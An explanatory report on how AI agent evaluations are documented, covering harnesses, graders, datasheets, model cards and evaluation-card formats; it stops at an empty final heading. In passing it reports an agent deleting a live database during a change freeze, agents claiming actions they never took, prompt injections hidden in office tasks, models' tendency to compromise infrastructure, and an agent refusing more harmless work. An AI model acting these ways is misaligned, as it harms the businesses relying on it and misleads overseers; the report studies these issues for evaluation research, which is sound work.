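# Documenting how AI agents are evaluated: evaluation cards, model cards and datasheets

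## What an agent evaluation is and why a score needs a record

An AI agent is an AI model inside software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools over several steps. A company might connect one to its order system and mailbox and leave it to settle customers' complaints. An agent evaluation tests such a system. The tester sets it tasks, lets it act, usually in a simulated or sealed-off environment, and decides whether it did the job. Developers publish the results, mostly as percentages, in product announcements, on public leaderboards and in the documents that accompany a release. Each percentage depends on many choices that readers cannot see from the number alone, and evaluation documentation records those choices.

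### From answering to acting

A model on its own takes in text and returns text. If a shop worker asks it whether a refund is due, it can give an opinion, but the worker has to issue the refund. An agent can issue the refund itself. To do so, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, runs the task and collects the result. The model requests an action, such as looking up an order. The harness checks the request, executes it and returns the result to the model, which then requests its next action. This repeats until the model stops or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps.

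The environment consists of the files, databases and inboxes that the tools reach. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats a question-answering system as the smallest case of the same arrangement. Its harness only combines the question with the supplied material, and that material is the environment, which the system reads but does not change. All the added difficulty of testing agents arises when the environment can change.

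How much an agent can change depends largely on the harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components and insist on separating the sandbox from permissions. The sandbox is a technical boundary around the files, networks and programs that the agent can reach. Permissions determine which actions inside that boundary the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. Either can fail while the other works. An agent in an intact sandbox can still destroy records that it had no authority to touch, and a strict approval rule doesn't help once a process has escaped its sandbox. Testing an agent therefore includes testing the human approvals. An agent workflow is the whole process in which an agent does a task, including its tools, automatic checks and human approvals.

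### One test, from task to score

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench are widely used tests of customer-service agents. A second model plays the customer, and the agent receives a written company policy and tools that read and change a database. Each task is one problem with a defined starting point and a defined standard of success. In a retail task that *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces step by step, a customer has received two tablets, wants to return the dearer one, at 989.70 dollars, and asks for the money on a credit card. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original method of payment or to a gift card already on file. This customer had paid by gift card.

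A run is one attempt by an agent at one task; some papers call it a trial or a rollout. Testers usually repeat each task, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. In the run from *LedgerAgent*, the agent finds the order and offers to refund the credit card, and the customer agrees. An automatic check in the harness then intercepts the refund, compares it with the policy, refuses it and sends the model the reason, so that the agent can correct the destination. The trace is the step-by-step record of the run's messages, tool calls, results and changes.

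The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. An agent may finish by telling the customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The score is the sum of the grader's verdicts and includes no other details of the runs.

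A grader that checks only the outcome misses many of an agent's errors. In the tablet case, it would pass any run in which the money reached the gift card, even if the agent never took back its promise about the credit card. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) searched τ-bench runs by three models for such lapses, including misquoted policies and claims about actions that the agent had not taken. They found violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, depending on the model and the type of task. The exact percentages are open to dispute because GPT-5, one of the three models tested, made most of the judgements, while the researchers analysed 131 cases by hand.

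Graders also reject good work. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since incorporated corrections to its airline, retail and telecom tasks. According to Anthropic's guide, the model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then noticed that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected a longer decimal. After this and other faults were fixed, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

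Xiao and Cai (2026) isolated the grader's effect on scores more cleanly in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, an audit of nine benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to cases. One scorer deleted decimal points, so it read a tax bill of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting the scorer, without changing the models' answers, raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

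### The same model in different systems

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) defines the system under test as *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*), where *M* is the model, *H* the harness and *E* the environment. Changing any of the three makes a different system with different risks. However bad its judgement, a model can corrupt a file only if it has a tool for writing files. The paper includes an incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. With a read-only connection, the same model could have proposed the deletion without doing any harm.

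In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the harness can matter. They built 128 simulated office jobs and hid a malicious instruction in the material for each. With the model GLM-5.2, the attack succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% in the Nanobot harness. The model completed the legitimate job in 95.3% and 92.9% of runs, respectively, so a buyer who compared only these completion rates would have thought the systems interchangeable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a test in which its models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the public product's harness and instructions.

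An agent can also have a low rate of harm simply because it does less. Bisconti and colleagues found that GPT-5.3's rate of unsafe outcomes fell to 3.8% in one harness, but the agent had also become less willing to do harmless work, so its safety figure means little without its success figure.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that harnesses matter less, at least on average. It ran six models through four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of harness. Across 60,112 scored evaluations, the kind of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in results. These benchmarks mostly test how a model answers questions, for example on bias or flattery, so a harness can change less than it can in tasks where it controls payments or files. The average also hides opposite effects on different models. Inside a harness that splits a question into parts, Claude Opus 4.6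 lost 16.8 points on the flattery test, while Llama 4 gained 18.8.

Researchers also disagree about how much the harness affects measured ability. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often affects results more than the model does. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reply that almost all such comparisons run each pairing of model and harness only once. They ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did repeating a run unchanged. Some pairings still stood out. With one model, the harness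 OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below both others, and with another model it scored 14 points above one of them.

So the typical effect of a harness on ability may well be modest, and Zhang and colleagues probably overstate it. But nobody can predict the effect for a given pairing without testing it. Even Gringras, whose averages are the best evidence against large effects, concludes that safety needs testing in each configuration.

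Documentation should therefore identify a particular version of the whole system, and a product name is not enough to do that. Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular harnesses. Gertler and colleagues add that some agents edit their own tools and settings during a run, so they want the harness recorded as a versioned component, including those changes. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, proposes that any report of a score include at least the model version, the harness, the tool privileges, the rules for retries and time limits, the execution environment, usage figures where available, and details of the trace or the grader. If people approve some of the agent's actions, the report should also describe their role.

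### An invented example: the refund agent

In a hypothetical example, a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent can read orders, write replies and issue refunds, but refunds over 100 dollars need approval. The shop tests it on 200 requests, five times each, for 1,000 runs in all, and announces the result under the headline "90% success".

Real tests look much like this. Anthropic's guide sketches one in which a program checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and processed a refund of no more than 100 dollars, while a model judges the tone of the conversation. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which the agent may offer a small goodwill credit but needs approval from the finance department for anything larger. No such approval exists, and the customer demands far more than the limit. The agent fails if it promises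 the money or claims that it has passed the request on, even if it transfers nothing.

A reported success rate of 90% doesn't show which runs the evaluator counted. It could mean 900 successes in 1,000 runs, or fewer successes if the evaluator first excluded runs that crashed. Xiao and Cai found an undisclosed exclusion of this kind in the official scorer of one question-answering benchmark, which counted wrong answers against the score but left missing answers out of the total.

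The reader also cannot tell how the shop found errors. A program that compares refunds in the database with the expected amounts will catch an overpayment but miss a reply that gives the customer false information. If a model checked the replies, the 90% depends partly on how often that model was wrong.

Checking the agent's work also takes time. An employee can confirm the amount of a refund at a glance, but has to read the order, the correspondence and the policy to know whether the customer was entitled to it. The shop had expected answers to compare with during the test, but it has none in daily use, so an employee has to do that reading again each time the shop wants to be sure.

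The headline also leaves out what the agent was allowed to do. The 100-dollar limit may have been a sentence in the agent's instructions, which a model can disregard, or a rule in the harness, which blocks larger refunds whatever the model does. The 1,000 runs test whether the agent itself respects the limit only if the limit was a written instruction. It also matters whether an employee reviewed the larger refunds during the test or a script approved them all.

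Finally, the reader does not know whether the shop set a requirement for release in advance, or whether 90% met it. Without such a requirement, the shop could have called almost any figure a success. An overall percentage also counts a clumsy reply the same as a refund to the wrong customer, though the shop might reasonably tolerate many clumsy replies and no such refunds.

### Who ran the test, and where the record goes

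Readers will also want to know who did the testing. First-party evaluation is testing by the developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by an independent body. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, treats contracted evaluators as a second party. One publication can fall under more than one label. Of 248 sources that *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) classifies, 20 come from companies that tested their own model alongside competitors' models, so the results are first-party for the company's own model and third-party for the others.

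The line between internal and independent evaluation has become harder to draw. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their laboratories, with privileges similar to employees'. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes these commitments and criticizes independent evaluation's continued reliance on the goodwill of a few companies. When an evaluator works inside the developer's offices, a plain statement of who chose the tasks, who paid and who could hold back the results is more useful than a label.

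Three kinds of document can record parts of this information. A datasheet describes why and how a dataset's makers assembled it, what it contains and how others should use it. A model card describes a trained model's intended use, test results and limitations. An evaluation card describes who ran a test, what they tested, how they tested it and what they found. For the refund agent, a datasheet would describe the 200 requests, a model card the model inside the agent, and an evaluation card the 1,000 runs.

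## Datasheets and model cards: what they record and how they are used

Researchers proposed the datasheet and the model card in 2018, years before a business could have used a language model as an agent to issue refunds. Both formats were a response to teams using other people's datasets and models for purposes the makers had not considered, and discovering the faults only when the people affected complained.

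### Datasheets

In electronics, even the simplest component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) proposed the same for datasets, which had no equivalent at the time. Its examples of what can go wrong include three commercial programs that classified gender almost perfectly for lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33% for darker-skinned women.

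The format serves the makers of a dataset as well as its users. Makers should read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans, and answer them as the work proceeds. Users should then know enough to judge whether the dataset suits their task. There are about fifty questions, in seven groups:

- Motivation: who made the dataset, for what purpose and with whose money.
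- Composition: what each item represents, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, what labels they carry, and whether they contain errors or confidential material.
- Collection process: how and when the makers obtained the data, what they paid the workers, and whether the people concerned consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the makers changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
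- Uses: what people have done with the dataset, and what they should not do with it.
- Distribution: who may have it, and under what licence.
- Maintenance: who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions for about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were all in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking dataset makers whether they complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. They oppose filling in datasheets automatically because they want makers to think about the answers. They concede that nobody can foresee every misuse of a dataset, and that a datasheet does not prove what the dataset contains.

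### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, a group mostly at Google that included Gebru, applied the idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). People choosing a model had no way to find out beforehand what kinds of error it made, or for which people. A model card should give them this information in one or two pages. The group intended the cards for many readers, including software developers, policymakers and the people affected by a model's output. Those affected might use a card to seek a remedy.

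The paper includes two sample cards. One documents a model that detects smiles in photographs, and it shows what belongs in each of the nine sections.

| Section | What it records | In the smile-detection card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos, adding cartoon smiles, helping blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotions |
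| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
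| Training data | The same for training, as far as the developer can disclose it | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by gender and age group |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, and steps taken against them | All faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | Only two gender classes; no labels for skin type |

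At the chosen threshold, the four overall error rates were between 4% and 14%, but errors varied by group. The false discovery rate, the share of the model's "smiling" labels that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the model missed a larger share of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may be a poor choice for a diverse public. They consider it better suited to an application that picks out "fun moments", where detecting smiles matters more than confirming their absence, and they suggest further training on pictures of older men.

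"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends reporting results for combinations of groups because separate results for each group can hide a problem. It gives the example of a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminating against them. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the women hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people hired for the factories were men.

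The other sample card compares the first and fifth versions of a model that scores comments for toxicity. The first performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card for one version would mislead users of the other. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want a new card with every release. They also admit that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of its writer, and they recommend outside audits as well.

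### Data cards, FactSheets and system cards

Later formats changed the document's length or what it describes. Google's data card, first released with its Open Images dataset, is a lighter datasheet. A fuller version followed in 2022, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies it as documentation for teams.

IBM's FactSheets, also from 2018, cover an AI service, meaning the whole system around a model (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025, *Model Cards Revisited*). A FactSheet can record matters that arise only once the system is running, such as how its operators monitor accuracy over time and whether it alerts users to unsuitable input.

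A system card is a developer's report on a released model or product, usually including safety tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o is an early example. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents system cards as the most comprehensive stage in this development. They come closest to documenting an agent, but few agents have their own, and the cards describe what the developer released, without the tools, instructions and approval rules that a customer adds.

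### What developers fill in

Hugging Face, the leading public site for sharing AI models, labels the text on each model's page a "model card" and does not check what it contains. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. An automated keyword search of the cards found a training section in 74.3%, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. Evaluation and limitations sections were more common among the hundred most downloaded models, at 47% and 39%.

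Even developers who wrote about evaluation tended to report one figure for a whole test dataset rather than break results down by group, which was the main point of the original proposal.

Keyword searches can miss a section or count an empty one as complete. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and company websites by hand, looking for 22 kinds of information. Of these, 18 each appeared in fewer than half of the documents. About a third of the documents named uses to avoid, and fewer than a tenth described any process for dealing with ethical problems. Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as GitHub documentation that never mentioned model cards, so the label alone seems to have made little difference to how much was documented.

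The hand count was generous because it scored vague answers the same as precise ones. For example, two cards both counted as describing their model's input. One identified its model as a Dutch version of BERT, a language model, but didn't state whether it could handle news, reviews or transcribed speech. The other, Nvidia's card for a people-detecting model, gave the exact image size and listed conditions in which the model could fail, including darkness, objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, and objects more than 20% hidden.

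These figures date from 2022, and cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that 67% of the 1.86 million models on the site had cards, with a median length of 238 words. When someone adapts an existing model, the new card is usually shorter and more often follows a template. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had a card.

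It is harder to tell whether the content has improved, because recent counts disagree widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a program to examine 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. On average, the program could complete only 19.5% of the fields for model-card information. It extracts structured fields, so it probably undercounts what developers write in ordinary prose. The 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* are a very small sample. *Learning From the Best* (2026) suggests a middling result for popular models, with sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards.

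Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relation between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in its card. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google used many of these keywords, while those for the Chinese model family Qwen used few. Three quarters of the 500 cards had some safety-specific content, but often this was only a disclaimer that the model "may generate harmful content", with no information about who tested the model, how they tested it, or under what conditions it failed.

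Puhlfürß and colleagues compared cards with a more demanding standard, a list of 43 things that documentation might explain, which they compiled from 26 AI ethics guidelines, three documentation formats, and existing studies and cards. The original model-card proposal covers 20 of them and FactSheets covers 24. Five cards that earlier studies had praised together covered 13, and five cards for models that were trending in early 2025 together covered 11. Ten cards are too few to give reliable percentages, but they show the same pattern as the larger counts, in which developers describe what a model can do and how they built it but write much less about who its errors might harm.

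### How documentation gets written, and whether anyone uses it

Developers might write better cards if they saw a benefit, such as more downloads. Liang and colleagues tested whether cards increase downloads by adding them to 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper spent about 40 minutes on each card. For comparison, the researchers selected 92 similar models and left their cards unchanged. They measured average weekly downloads for three weeks before and after adding the cards, then subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change in the models with new cards.

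Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. But the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving, and the holiday should have affected the comparison models too. Because the larger batch showed no effect, the experiment is weak evidence that cards attract users. It also could not show whether users who read a card chose a more suitable model.

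Bhat and colleagues instead tried to change the writers' habits with DocML, an extension to the notebook software in which many data scientists develop models. It displays the model-card sections beside the code, links each to the relevant code, and warns of empty sections before export. In a trial, eight people used the tool and eight worked without it. Each had to complete and update a card in which the researchers had planted three discrepancies with the code. Three of the eight with DocML added ethical considerations, and none of the others did. However, the tool did not help people find errors. Its users corrected nine discrepancies in total, and the other group corrected ten. The trial also could not show whether such reminders work in daily practice, because it tested people for an hour in a laboratory, when they had just read about model cards.

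Software can also write the cards. Liang and colleagues found that 85% of the few environmental-impact sections came from tools that train a model and fill in part of its card. This works for quantities a program can measure, but language models do less well when they write a whole card from a research paper. In *MetaGAI*, the best of ten models left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards, and also giving it the code repository and the documented model's web page barely helped. Coverage was weakest on ethics and maintenance, which papers say little about. The ten models were mostly small or cheap ones from 2025, so current models would probably omit less. They still need a source, however. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), considerably more sections were left empty when the research paper was withheld. A shop's private agent has no research paper, so someone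 has to write down its approval rules and the reasons for them.

### The refund agent in both formats

The invented shop from the previous section could record much of what readers need to know about its 200 test requests in a datasheet. Under composition, the shop would state whether they are a sample of real requests and give the expected outcome of each, which counts as a label. It would also list known errors, such as a request whose expected outcome contradicts the refund policy, and note any dependence on outside material, since these requests mean little without the order database and the right version of the policy. Under collection, it would explain who wrote or gathered the requests and whether customers agreed to their use. This information stays the same whichever agent attempts the requests. The datasheet would not include the five attempts at each request, the 1,000 runs or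 the 90% success rate, because these describe a particular test.

The model inside the agent probably already has a model card. The model's developer can give its version, licence, general test results and known weaknesses, but has never seen the shop's tools or policy.

The shop could write a second card that treats the whole agent as the model. Its "intended use" section would say that the agent handles only refund requests. The 1,000 runs would fit under "metrics", where Mitchell and colleagues ask how results vary and give an average of five runs as an example. "Factors" could include the size of the refund and the type of product, with a success rate for each. The harness might also go there, since factors include instruments and environments, though Mitchell and colleagues had cameras, lighting and humidity in mind.

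Other facts about the agent have no natural place in either document. The model card's "decision threshold" is the score at which a classifier changes its answer, so the 100-dollar limit does not belong there. Neither format has a field for what a system may do without approval, whether the harness enforces the limit, or what the approving employee did during the test. A careful writer could explain under "metrics" how the shop counted crashed runs and how often its grader was wrong, but no prompt calls for either. Both formats also omit the time an employee takes to check a refund and the result the shop required before release. Mitchell and colleagues assume that a review has found a model's benefits to outweigh its risks before anyone publishes the card, but they provide no section for the standard that the review applied.

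Model documentation generally lacks information about human control. Several of the guidelines that Puhlfürß and colleagues analysed call for an explanation of how people can override a model, but none of the three formats or the ten cards includes one. The program that Erfan and colleagues used has a field for a system's type of autonomy, but the field was empty for all 97,940 models, possibly because the program had no source for that information.

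### Extending the model card

Mitchell and colleagues expected others to adapt their nine sections, which they did not intend as a complete list, so a developer could add the missing headings and keep a familiar format. There are precedents for such additions. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that datasheets already contain some of the information that security specialists need, and that a few more questions would supply the rest. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card to accompany shared models, with fields for the models each one derives from and for its safety tests. A draft standard from September 2025, which *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses as a reference, has one template for datasets, another for models, and appendices that extend them.

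A model card for an agent would need new headings, but keeping it up to date would be harder. The card would have to cover the harness, tools and permissions as well as the model, so the rule that every release needs a new card would apply to a change in any of them. Since popular harnesses change daily, the card's maintainers would need to decide which changes are large enough to require another test, and mark older results as belonging to an earlier version of the system.

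The model's developer could also no longer be the only author, because it cannot report on approval rules that each customer sets. Either the customer would write a separate card, or both would contribute to one and sign their parts. The headings would also need exact definitions, because "Human oversight: yes" would satisfy a count like that of Bhat and colleagues even if the employee had approved every refund without looking.

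Limitations and evaluation were headings from the start, but most developers in the 2022 count left them out, so someone has to require developers to fill them in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that registries refuse any training dataset that lacks a datasheet, and a buyer or hosting platform could apply a similar rule to agents.

Even a complete and enforced model card would have trouble covering every agent evaluation, because one model may run inside thousands of agents, and different people may test each agent many times under different rules. A model card extended to cover these tests would need a separate entry for each one, with its own date, author and system version. Those entries would amount to evaluation cards, and keeping them as separate documents would let an outside tester publish one without waiting for the developer to revise the model card.

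## Evaluation cards: documents about the test itself

Several groups have proposed standard documents for evaluations since 2024, and their names are easy to confuse. EvalCards and Evaluation Cards are separate proposals, and the samples in a third, Eval Factsheets, are headed "evaluation card". They are easier to tell apart by what each one describes. For the invented shop's refund agent, a BenchmarkCard or an Eval Factsheet would describe the test of 200 requests, whichever agent took it. An EvalCard would list one model's results on many tests. An Audit Card would describe the people who ran the test and the conditions they worked under. STREAM is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, though many of its questions would also suit a refund test. Evaluation Cards come from a system that gathers published results from many sources and shows what is missing from each.

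### The test as a method

BenchmarkCards document benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and its card explains what it measures and how to interpret the results. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reports link to such a card for each benchmark they name, so that readers can look up its methods and limitations.

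*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) covers any kind of evaluation, including those in which people or models judge the answers. Its form has 27 questions, some compulsory, in five groups: who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what material it consists of, how it works, and how reliable it is.

One sample factsheet documents MT-Bench, a test of conversation with 80 two-part questions. Two models answer the same question, and GPT-4 picks the better answer. The factsheet records that GPT-4's choices agreed with people's 80% of the time. It also records that the testers swapped the order of the answers to control for GPT-4's bias towards one position, and that GPT-4 remains biased towards certain styles. This information about the grader's reliability is an addition to what datasheets and model cards prompt for. The sample for HumanEval, a programming test, notes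 that the format of the prompt affects performance by 10%.

A factsheet describes a method and leaves most results to other documents, so many model cards can refer to the same factsheet. The shop could write one for its test and keep it after replacing the model inside the agent. The shop would still need another document for the agent's tools and approval rules, which the scheme does not cover.

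### One model's results

An EvalCard covers a single model. Dhar and colleagues designed it after reviewing 68 papers on evaluation reporting. For each ability, the card gives the benchmark, the metric, the prompting method and the score. It also lists the languages and types of input the developer tested, the safety results, and any risk assessments by outsiders.

They then tried to complete the card for three models from 2024 and 2025, using whatever the developers had published. The developers of Qwen3-4B-Base claimed in their announcement that they had trained it in 119 languages. The researchers checked the benchmarks one at a time and could identify 63 languages that the tests covered. They found no safety results. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 capability scores but could not establish the metric for any of them. OLMo 2, an open model, had much fuller documentation, but its developers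 reported safety as one average over six datasets, so a reader could not separate toxicity from bias. The space for outside risk assessments stayed empty on all three cards.

Three models are too few to generalize from, but the exercise shows that a fixed layout can expose omissions that a reader of a long report might not notice. The layout suits models better than agents because it has columns for prompting but none for the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Qwen's card includes a score of 57.6 on a test of tool use but doesn't give the metric or describe the harness.

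### The testers and their circumstances

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a formal evaluation. The card has six headings: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Throughout, the writer should justify the choices made and state assumptions and limitations. The card can be a section of a model card or system card instead of a separate document.

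Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 to see how much of this information was already public. They gave each heading 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for comprehensive information. Reports scored fairly well on what the auditors evaluated (1.25 on average) and how (1.15), but averaged 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on selection and payment.

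Only three of the 20 reports contained at least minimal information about selection and payment, and all three came from developers. Reports by outside bodies, including METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute, scored zero under this heading. An outside tester's name on a report therefore gives readers little basis for judging its independence. The scores measure only openness, so a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

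### Chemical and biological tests

Many developers test whether a new model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and they cite the results when they argue that the model is safe to release. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It covers benchmarks but not other methods, such as experiments on how much a model helps people.

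The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. A published rubric defines what earns partial and full credit. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen the detail.

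In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

Of the 23 criteria in their count, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven. These figures combine the best parts of all three reports, and no report came close to that level for any single test. Counting partly met criteria, Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any one test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. The developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology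 test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for it.

The same virology test shows how an unexplained choice of method can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later required the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

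All three reports lacked a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and a statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. For an agent, the account of methods would have to include the harness. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold this information because it is commercially valuable or could help attackers. They compared one season's reports, all published before the standard existed. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

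### How the EvalEval system works

All of these formats depend on someone filling them in. In June 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who study evaluation, released Evaluation Cards, which instead use software to collect results that others have already published. According to the coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the system never estimates a missing score, keeps developers' results separate from outsiders', and displays every gap.

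To decide what a good record contains, the coalition first reviewed 52 papers and interviewed people who run evaluations or use the results. It reports ten interviews in some places and twelve in others, and its participant list has twelve entries. From the review and interviews, it drew up 28 fields covering such things as a benchmark's goals, scoring, intended uses and known limitations.

The EvalEval Coalition's *What Evaluation Cards is built on* describes the two existing projects that the records come from. Every Eval Ever is a shared collection of results from papers, model cards and leaderboards. Auto-BenchmarkCards automatically generates descriptions of the benchmarks.

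The software then splits each record into single scores and gives each score a path with five levels: benchmark family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. A composite is a bundle of benchmarks, and a split is a part of one benchmark, such as its questions in one language. For example, a record for GPT-4o from HELM, a family of tests, contained six numbers. One was 71.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The software filed it under the HELM family, the HELM Capabilities composite, the MMLU-Pro benchmark and HELM's own metric for that test, so readers can see it beside other organizations' MMLU-Pro results. Another number, 63.4%, was the average of the benchmark scores, so the software labelled it a summary and kept it out of comparisons between benchmarks.

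Matching names is the error-prone step, because sources spell the same benchmark differently and use similar names for different benchmarks. The coalition checked 200 names of each type by hand and found that the software had correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and only 77.4% of benchmarks.

Finally, the system computes four signals, which the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* defines in detail:

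- **Reproducibility** indicates whether the record contains the settings needed to run the test again. In June these were the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, and the maximum length of the output. For tests of agents, the record also needed the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. One missing setting was enough for a flag.
- **Completeness** is the share of the 28 fields that a benchmark's record fills. A field with several parts earns partial credit, so two parts out of four count as half a field.
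- **Provenance** covers who reported the score, whether anyone else did, and what risks are associated with the benchmark.
- **Comparability** concerns scores for the same model, benchmark and metric. The system raises a flag if the highest and lowest differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. It checks for differences between one reporter's setups and for differences between reporters.

The signals are not grades, and the system has no pass mark. Researchers can see exactly which settings are missing, while policymakers get a simpler view with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* links to further guides for model developers, journalists and the general public.

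### What the audit found

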